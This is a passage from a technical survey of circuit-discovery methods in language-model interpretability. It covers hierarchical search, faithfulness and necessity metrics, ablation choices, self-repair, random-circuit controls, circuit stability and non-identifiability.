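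The paper also credits both *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* and the hybrid method of Gu and colleagues to the wrong people. Despite these problems, the experiments may still have taken place, and the code and circuits are available on request. But until someone reproduces the results, they are not good evidence that the method works on a 70-billion-parameter model.

### What a hierarchical search would need

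The basic idea still works despite these problems if the search forms its groups before computing the detailed graph. In a local replacement model, one backward pass can trace the sources of a cluster's combined input. For an indirect-object prompt in Llama-3.2-1B, tracing every active feature separately would take about 4,188 backward passes. Tracing 64 clusters would take 64 passes, plus one for each feature in the clusters the search opens.

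The combined input is useful only if the features in a cluster do similar things. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often clustered neurons work against each other. It traced neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on the Dallas question and others like it, then clustered them in several ways. With three standard methods, between 10% and 23% of the pairs that shared a cluster had opposite effects on every recorded output. ADAG's own method, which compares both what activates two neurons and what they promote, and treats negative similarity as zero, reduced this to 0.1% or less. ADAG forms its clusters only after tracing and thresholding the neurons, so it makes a circuit easier to read but does not shorten the search. Grouping features before tracing would require similarities from other prompts, and features that agree on those prompts might still conflict on a new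 one.

Better evidence supports deciding on large sets before small ones. *Slaying the Hydra* introduces JuntaLearner, a method that gives every attention head a trainable score. At each step, it samples random sets of heads, favouring those with high scores, patches each set as a whole and raises the scores of heads in sets with large effects. The sets start large and shrink during training. On GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a statistical model fitted to the training runs predicted better results from shrinking sets than from training on single heads throughout.

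JuntaLearner avoids permanently excluding heads because its groups are temporary, so a head missing from one group can appear in the next with different heads. On the slowest Llama task, training took 14 to 16 minutes, while patching every head separately took 97. But on the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than patching. The gain in quality was also small. With one fixed configuration per model, removing the chosen heads scored an average of 0.65, against 0.64 for the ranking from separate patching, on a scale where 1 means as much damage as patching all heads.

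HAGD's other main idea is that a network can learn from known circuits where to look in new ones. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) tested a similar idea on GPT-2 small. A reinforcement-learning agent starts with the 3,000 edges that rank highest on gradient scores. It can cut 1 to 30 edges at a time, cut every edge out of one component, or stop. Khadka trained the agent on twelve behaviours, then froze it and applied it to seven new ones.

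The agent found circuits of 480–1,175 edges for the new behaviours, and these contained most or all of the heads that earlier studies had identified. Brief further training on each behaviour reduced the circuits to 290–700 edges. The agent did not match a separate search for each behaviour on circuit size or computation, and it could not recover any edge outside the initial 3,000. Still, the experiment tested the agent on behaviours it had not been trained on, and a learned method for choosing clusters needs the same kind of test.

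To test hierarchical search convincingly, researchers would run the search with and without the hierarchy on the same features and count every forward and backward pass, including those used to build the graph and form the clusters. They would also patch the contents of a random sample of rejected clusters, both alone and together with parts of the accepted circuit, and report the largest effect the search missed. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so researchers could check every rejected component.

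## Measuring how much of the behaviour the circuit carries

A search returns the parts of the model that score best. To test whether those parts carry the behaviour, researchers run the model with only the circuit intact, then with only the circuit removed. These two tests come first because they take few runs. Checking that the circuit is complete and has no surplus parts takes many more runs, and is worth doing only if the circuit passes the first two tests.

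### Prompts the search has not seen

Researchers have to test a circuit on prompts that were kept out of the search, because some parts score highly in the search by luck, and a test on the same prompts would count that luck as success. Yan and colleagues rank their units and compute mean activations on training prompts, fix the circuit at each size, and only then measure it on a test split. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four separate sets of prompts: one for the search, one for choosing among the finished circuits, one for the final test and one for computing the means. The set for choosing is easy to forget, but it is needed because picking the best of thirty circuits by score can also favour a circuit that happens to suit those prompts.

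A new sentence template is a harder test of the circuit than new names in a familiar template, and passing it is better evidence that the circuit produces the behaviour across different wordings.

### Keeping only the circuit

The sufficiency test leaves the circuit as it is and ablates everything else. Researchers usually report the result as faithfulness. If m is the task score, M the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the model with everything ablated, then

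faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, the fully ablated model −1 and the circuit 3. The faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the distance between the ablated model and the full one. Some papers divide the circuit's score by the full model's, which gives 0.75 here. The two methods differ most for weak circuits. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 would get 0.2 from the first method and 0 from the second.

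A circuit with a logit difference of 5 would have a faithfulness of 1.2. Scores above 1 are common because a circuit can leave out parts of the model that lower the right answer's logit. These scores are still errors, and the errors can be large. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M, which is further from 1 than an empty circuit's score of 0. As the circuit grew, its score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1.

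### Removing the circuit

The necessity test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. It uses the same formula, but replaces m(C) with the score of the model without the circuit, and the ideal result is 0. If ablating the circuit in the example leaves a logit difference of 0.5, the result is (0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.3, so parts outside the circuit can still produce 30% of the behaviour.

Removing almost any part of a model does some damage, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, subtract the damage from removing an equally large random set of components. A circuit that passes this test may still not be specific to its task. In five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, they removed circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs, selected with integrated gradients. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing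 another task's circuit did. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs, which the models apparently need for nearly everything. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard in their indirect-object study. A circuit is complete if it responds to damage as the full model does. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the model should leave about the same score:

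m(C without K) ≈ m(M without K).

If K is the whole circuit, this comparison is the necessity test, which is why Arora and colleagues call their necessity score completeness. But K can be any subset of the circuit, and a circuit of 26 heads has 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only some of them.

A circuit is minimal if it has no surplus parts. Take a model that performs a task whenever component R works and at least one of P and Q does. A fourth component, X, plays no role. Performance is either 1 or 0:

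| Circuit | Circuit alone | Model without the circuit | Test it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 0 | Sufficiency |
| P, R | 1 | 0 | Completeness |
| P, Q, R, X | 1 | 0 | Minimality |
| P, Q, R | 1 | 0 | None |

The circuit consisting of P and R passes both basic tests. But removing P stops the behaviour in the circuit and not in the full model, where Q replaces P's function. If the task didn't need R, P alone would be sufficient but not necessary.

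The definition of minimality has to allow for backups. Wang and colleagues keep a component if removing it matters after some other set of components has been removed, so P stays because it matters once Q is missing. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026), a study of a small radar model, uses a simpler rule. A circuit must pass set thresholds for sufficiency and necessity, and it is minimal if it fails whenever a single component is deleted. By that rule {P, Q, R} is not minimal, because {P, R} also passes. Pruning by single deletions can therefore make a complete circuit incomplete.

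Few large circuits are likely to be minimal, even by the simple rule. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges. In the resulting circuits for identifying indirect objects, typically only 15% of the edges mattered when removed alone. Seven circuits were small enough to test every subset, and five of them contained a smaller circuit that was still faithful. Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on the units chosen. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that dividing the nodes more finely can make a circuit with surplus parts minimal.

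### What goes in place of the missing parts

All these scores depend on the values that replace the ablated activations. Replacing them with zeros removes even the constant output that a mean would preserve, while using activations from a counterfactual prompt keeps whatever the two prompts share. The circuit therefore has to supply a different amount of the model's computation under each choice.

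Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that whether an edge belongs to a circuit can depend on how it is ablated. They use a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its mechanism is known. The model computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only each token's position, which is the same on every prompt. Replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zero removes the position information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods, all based on counterfactual activations, against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and none recovered it fully. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when the search and the reference circuit used the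 same kind of ablation.

Miller and colleagues retested the hand-found indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. They had ablated whole nodes by replacing activations with their means, and had distinguished between token positions. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues used counterfactual activations instead of means or ignored token positions, and rose when they computed the means over more prompts.

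Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the scores substantially. A node test keeps every connection between the retained heads, even those outside the proposed circuit. An edge test cuts these, so it is the right test for a circuit defined by its edges. The most exact test of the original hypothesis, which ablated edges and distinguished token positions, gave a median score well over 100%.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Near-ties in the full model produce enormous ratios, so it is safer to average first, as Arora and colleagues do. But the averaged score doesn't show how much the prompts vary. For the indirect-object circuit, Miller and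 colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

Later work confirms that the replacement value matters, but not that one choice is always stricter. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored four indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small. They also tried optimal ablation, a technique that Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, proposed. Here it replaces each activation with a constant trained to keep the predictions close to the full model's:

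| Circuit | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Of the four circuits, the Edge Pruning circuit scores furthest from 1 with means but closest with counterfactual activations, which Edge Pruning uses in training. The hand-found circuit goes from second closest to furthest. All four circuits score lower with counterfactual activations than with means, as Miller and colleagues found. But on a second task, completing the documentation of Python functions, two of the four score higher with counterfactual activations.

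A circuit can fail completely when it is tested with a different ablation from the one used to find it. *Circuit Condensation* found its circuits with counterfactual activations and retested some of them with mean activations. On the documentation task, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Other findings don't depend on the replacement value. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose worked examples all give sums that are one too large. Ablating a few attention heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every prompt, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or an activation specific to the prompt.

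Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the task's definition. Replacing activations with zeros suits a circuit that should include the computation that makes the model output a name at all, while replacing them with their means suits a circuit that only has to determine the right name. Gao and colleagues prefer to replace activations with means rather than with activations from paired prompts. In their early experiments, patching between pairs made good scores much easier to get but gave unsatisfying circuits, because it misses essential parts that are equally active on both prompts.

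The choice of ablation can also change which of two circuits looks better. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated methods had found for four tasks in pretrained models. They counted how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score, measured by KL divergence, agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. This happened in 18.0% of pairs with counterfactual activations, 27.6% with means and 41.2% with zeros. Their measure of agreement also used counterfactual activations, which favoured that choice, so the rates do not prove zeros are worse in general. In the 18.0% of pairs misranked with counterfactual activations, the better-scoring circuit's agreement was on average only one or two percentage points lower.

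Geng and colleagues attribute these reversals to the unusual inputs that the retained components receive when everything around them is ablated. They took 100 reversals that persisted on new prompts and restored the full model's signals on some connections outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of connections that, when restored, made the better circuit score higher on faithfulness, again on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 sets per case, so the result shows that some set usually works, but not that any set would. Some circuits may fail mainly because they lack a supporting signal from outside.

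### The same answer from a different distribution

Task scores depend on the probabilities of only a few tokens. Suppose the full model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and seven other tokens 0.1 each. A circuit also gives the right answer 0.3, but gives the seven others 0.001 each and spreads the rest thinly over unrelated tokens. The top token is unchanged, and the logit difference between the right answer and one of the seven rises from 1.10 to 5.70, so the circuit scores higher than the model. But the KL divergence is 3.22 and the total variation distance is 0.69, which means that more than two thirds of the probability has moved to other tokens.

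Total variation is easier to interpret than KL divergence, which has no upper limit and grows quickly when the circuit gives almost no probability to a token that the model gives high probability. In large models, matching the model's top token can take far fewer edges than matching its distribution. In the s-Trace results, recovering the top token took about a tenth as many edges as recovering half of the probability. Bayat Makou and colleagues separately report KL divergence, accuracy on the top 1, 5 and 10 tokens, necessity and size, which is better than combining them into one score.

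An average over prompts can also hide how poorly a circuit matches the model when the model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked whether indirect-object circuits predict the same name as GPT-2 small. With mean ablation, the four circuits in the table agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answers correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. The hand-found circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.956, reproduced 15.2% of the errors and, because there are only two candidate names, gave the right answer on the rest.

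Part of the gap could arise because errors tend to be near-ties between answers, which a small change can tip either way. But on the indirect-object task, a gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. They also added 63 nodes to the hand-found circuit, each a head at a particular position. On 26,000 new prompts, this raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. A circuit meant to explain errors has to be tested on errors, because the model made only 225 of them on these prompts, and the original circuit could miss nearly all of them and still score very well on average.

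Another way to look beyond a circuit's average performance is to search for the prompts on which it does worst. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits had the largest KL divergence from the full model. Two of these, the indirect-object and documentation circuits, behaved differently from the model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

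### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, later components often change their output and make up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in models recalling facts and connects it with the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found the effect across ordinary training text even when they ablated single heads, but it was partial and noisy.

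Because of self-repair, ablating a single component understates its contribution. If a head adds 4 to the right answer's score, and later components make up 1.5 when it is ablated, the score falls by only 2.5.

A model has no obvious reason to learn to repair damage that never occurs in normal use. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the later components are instead counterweights, which oppose the earlier component all the time. In the example, the head adds 4 and a counterweight subtracts 1.5 in the intact model. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the total falls by 2.5 instead of 4, which looks like a repair.

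To test this, they adjusted a signal gradually instead of deleting it. The task was to judge whether statements are true, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict in each model. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to different strengths λ, where 1 is the normal activation, 0 has no information about the verdict, and −1 is the activation for the opposite verdict. They measured the contribution E of 81 later units and fitted a straight line to each:

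E(λ) = own + γλ.

A unit with a negative γ opposes the signal. Of the 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, whereas a backup that switches on only after damage should stay flat and then jump. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights. Lines fitted at strengths 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

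They acknowledge that two intermediate points cannot rule out other smooth curves. They also chose the units for outputs that favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere, and three of the ten heads did not fit the account. Still, the account explains much of what looks like repair without requiring the model to detect damage. It also changes the interpretation of the 2.5 in the example, which correctly measures the head's net effect and understates only its direct contribution.

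The same scale shows why zero ablation can be misleading. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Its neutral value is 2, so setting it to 0 corresponds to λ = −2, which pushes the model further towards "false" than a false statement would.

The practical remedy in a necessity test is to remove suspected substitutes together with the circuit, as *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* does through conditional co-ablation.

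### Returning to the original model

A circuit of learned features can pass every test inside a replacement model and still misdescribe the original model. The local replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* matches the original's output by construction, so this match is not evidence that the circuit is accurate. The evidence has to come from changing something in both models and comparing the effects.

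The researchers change a feature's activation, insert its altered output into the original model over a range of layers, and measure later features and the prediction. They hold the attention weights at their normal values, as in the graph, so the test cannot detect effects that work by changing where the model attends.

Across pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the earlier feature had on the later one. On 20 prompts, a feature's total influence was also a better predictor of the effect its ablation had on the output than its activation or its direct edge to the output. These results support using influence to decide which features to study.

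The match between whole models is weaker. One layer after a change, the effects in the local replacement model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error is in the direction of the effect rather than its size. The differences compound from layer to layer, so a short step in an attribution graph is more trustworthy than a long chain. In later layers, the size of the effects can also be badly wrong, and more so with larger transcoders, possibly because the local model freezes the normalisation divisors.

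Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59 along separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed and the size stayed about right, as the graph predicts. The new last digit, 8, fits 9 + 9, but reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that would fit 6 + 6. The experiment confirms that the paths are separate but not exactly what each one computes.

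Sufficiency scores for circuits from different replacement models are comparable only if the replacements perform similarly, because Yan and colleagues divide a circuit's task score by the score of its own replacement before pruning. Suppose the original model has a logit difference of 4, and a poor replacement has only 1. A circuit from that replacement with a logit difference of 0.95 gets a sufficiency of 95%, although it retains less than a quarter of the original behaviour. Their rule of comparing only replacements whose losses differ by at most 0.001 is meant to prevent this, and they left one trained alternative out of the circuit comparison because it never reached a comparable loss. They also repeated the GPT-2 comparison on the same circuits with zeros instead of means, and their method still needed fewer edges.

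Two replacements can have the same loss on general text, such as web pages, even though one has lost most of its ability to do a particular task, such as identifying indirect objects. Also dividing each replacement's task score by the original model's would reveal this difference.

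## Checking for chance results, unstable circuits and missed parts

A faithfulness score near 1 shows that a set of parts can reproduce the behaviour. It does not show whether a random set would have done as well, whether a second search would return the same parts, or whether the model also uses parts the search never reached.

### Random models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It lists published cases in which feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery gave plausible explanations of networks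 with random weights, which have learned nothing.

The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B copies of the model with random weights and compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes at every layer told positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings and remains after random layers process them.

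The test does not carry over directly to circuits. A random model can't do the task, so it scores about the same intact as fully ablated, and faithfulness divides by the difference between those scores, which is close to zero. A random model's predictions also probably change little whatever one ablates, so almost any circuit would do well on KL divergence. Randomising only some of the layers, another option in the paper, leaves more to measure. For most circuits, though, comparing the circuit with random ones in the trained model is more informative.

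### Random circuits and statistical tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues build each random circuit by taking random walks through the graph from input to output, adding paths until the circuit has the required number of edges. A candidate passes their sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, at a significance level of 5%. With 100 random circuits, it has to be more faithful than at least 96.

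The circuits found by hand in GPT-2 small for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks beat even random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so chance is not a plausible explanation for their scores.

Three stricter tests compare a circuit with the ideal:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to have the higher score. The test allows each a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.
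- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

The results get worse as the models become less artificial:

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
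| Two circuits with known answers | Compiled from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Copying repeated sequences | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Documenting Python functions | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the gap, which makes it an odd measure of quality. A circuit that scores 0.01 above the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 2 above it on half the prompts and 2 below it on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

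In the minimality tests, removing about half the edges from the greater-than circuit, or about 20% from the indirect-object circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. ACDC recovered only a quarter of the hand-found greater-than circuit, but this is weaker evidence against ACDC if half of that circuit was unnecessary.

Random circuits are easier or harder to beat depending on how researchers draw them. Bayat Makou and colleagues picked edges uniformly from the whole graph, and each of their 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of the same size. This is a weak control, since a few per cent of the edges scattered over a graph rarely form the chains needed for a task. Random circuits can also score above zero. In *Query Circuits* (2025), their faithfulness was 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice tests, so a circuit scoring 0.15 there would be no better than chance.

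A group of parts can affect the answer more than a random group does and still have nothing to do with the content of the task. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to rephrased and new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because those values hardly vary. Only this replacement test showed that the neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, with no sign that they carry information about a particular country.

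### Searching again on different inputs

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested stability by changing the words in a task without changing the task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the same five words again, and the model has to predict the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands in the training data, or from a mixed control. The researchers ran ACDC on three separate samples for each of these five conditions, in five Pythia models.

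The table gives the overlap between circuits, meaning the edges they share divided by the edges in either. It also gives the share of a circuit's edges that turned up in all five conditions, and how much of the circuit's accuracy those edges retain alone:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Edges in all five conditions | Accuracy they retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 74% | 71% |
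| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 51% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 36% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 39% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 27% | 14% |

Word frequency has a reliable but very small effect on which edges ACDC keeps. Most of the variation in edges appears between two samples from the same frequency band, and it is greatest in the largest model. Yet a circuit found on one sample was about as accurate on another sample from the same band as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

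A somewhat larger core remains constant. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The strict core also contains a disproportionate number of previous-token heads and induction heads, the known mechanism for this kind of copying. Edges found in only one condition had no accuracy on their own, and about 1% of them appeared in all three samples.

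The researchers also added each band's "band-specific" edges to the strict core, which raised accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band itself. In every model, the gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added sets probably include every circuit edge outside the core, not just those unique to one band. If so, the experiment shows that whole circuits transfer between bands, which is still evidence against specialisation by frequency.

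In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits from common words were 72% accurate on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and include most of the edges in the common-word circuits. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found circuits with different edges that transferred broadly, but it did not find this asymmetry.

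The researchers argue that different edge sets can be one mechanism, and that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable versions. Transfer alone would not prove this, because if a model can do a task through either of two parts, P or Q, the circuit with P and the circuit with Q work on the same prompts even if P and Q compute the answer in different ways. The shared core is better evidence, as is a positive control in which the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Their method detected the difference in the six models where direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used separate components.

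The researchers could see the instability only by cutting individual edges. When they instead kept every outgoing connection of any component in the core, the core's accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points, and the missing edges no longer seemed to matter. They recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five points.

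### Changing the settings or the sentence

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varies the analyst's choices and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The study ran the indirect-object task on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of scoring method, ablation, corrupted prompts, measure, threshold, prompt variant and random seed, all taken from published code. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The circuits' agreement in function was also barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two most common summaries were that the behaviour is mainly in the early layers (41%) and that it is mainly in the late layers (28%).

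Some of this disagreement arises because the circuits differ in size, from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 200-edge one overlaps with it by only 5%. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges, which seems too few for a task in which a manual count found 26 heads taking part. But even among pairs of the same size, 27% differed in which third of the model dominates. The figure for random circuits was 38%, so the searches find more than chance would, though less than a reader of a single circuit would assume.

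The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and checked that every circuit performed the task, while Mahale changed choices that partly define the question, such as the ablation. A circuit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings used to find it, and agreement between runs with one configuration doesn't show that other reasonable configurations would give the same result.

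Changing the sentence template also changes the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds low overlap between the circuits for different templates even in a model with only 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million, so sparse weights do not solve the problem. The low overlap may reflect a real difference in how a model processes each template. In the traces by Franco and colleagues, one name mover head received different signals depending on the order of the names.

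### Several circuits that fit equally well

More data would remove instability caused by sampling, but it would not help if several circuits fit the behaviour perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether circuits are identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that enough data would determine them uniquely.

Researchers trained tiny networks, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. These networks are small enough to test every circuit. In one of them, 85 circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these have different intermediate steps. Starting from an algorithm and looking for its steps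 in the activations did not identify a single explanation either, since both algorithms the researchers tried fitted the network, in 159 places altogether.

No network had just one circuit interpretation, and widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each gate.

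*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many incompatible circuits remain even after one keeps only the minimal ones, though the count of 85 overstates the problem if it includes working circuits with harmless extra connections. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can decide between the circuits, because it would mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one more node.

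Yavuz tested language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, much larger than these toy networks, on two-step questions such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Setting 12 selected neurons to their activations from the first-step question made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Random neurons never did this. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The smallest subsets that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it.

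The model could still have only one mechanism. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1, and the lead is 3.5. Any four of them change the answer, and the 12 contain three separate sets of four. The measured effects did add up approximately. Separate subsets were also much more common when the lead was small (13 of 15 cases) than when it was large (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data.

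*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) turns the same idea into a theorem, proving that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. If edges contribute additively to the output, the number of subsets grows much faster than the number of distinguishable totals. For example, twenty edges have about a million subsets. If their totals lie within a range of 10 and differences below 0.01 don't affect the answer, there are about a thousand distinguishable totals, so an average of a thousand subsets share each one. The proof assumes that contributions are roughly linear, which is false where parts work only together or replace each other.

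### Does uniqueness matter?

One pragmatic reply is that an explanation is useful if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people change it, even if other explanations would work as well. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, provided that researchers state the purpose. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour, because a second sufficient route would still produce it.

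Another reply is to ask more of the circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two nodes, A and B, both copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The table shows the output of the model and of each circuit, with missing nodes set to zero:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
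| Circuit with A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits (A alone, B alone, and both together) match the model exactly. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between A and B, and a rule that treats the two nodes alike cannot break it. When A or B is forced to 1, only the circuit with both nodes matches the model. Testing more interventions can only shrink the set of circuits that match exactly. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Until someone finds them, researchers should report that several circuits fit instead of presenting one as the answer.

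### Benchmarks and what carries over

Researchers can check whether a search found the right circuit only when they already know the true one. InterpBench provides small transformers with known circuits, and Yin and colleagues used it to test CircuitLasso. The *MIB* benchmark by Mueller and colleagues covers larger, ordinary models whose true circuits nobody knows, so a high rank on it does not show that a method found the only circuit or the complete one.

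A version of EAP-IG had the best average score in the original *MIB* results. MAttr is the latest leader, but its circuits exaggerate the model's behaviour, so a method can rank high without its circuits closely matching the model.

A high average rank does not guarantee good results on a new task. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG circuits of the same size:

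| Model | Accuracy of ACDC circuits | Accuracy of EAP-IG circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 | 0.02 |

They kept the highest-scoring edges without requiring a connected circuit, which probably explains much of the gap. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach half the model's accuracy, and the factor was largest for the largest model. A comparison on Pythia-70M alone would have made the gap look much smaller than it is at 1.4 billion parameters.

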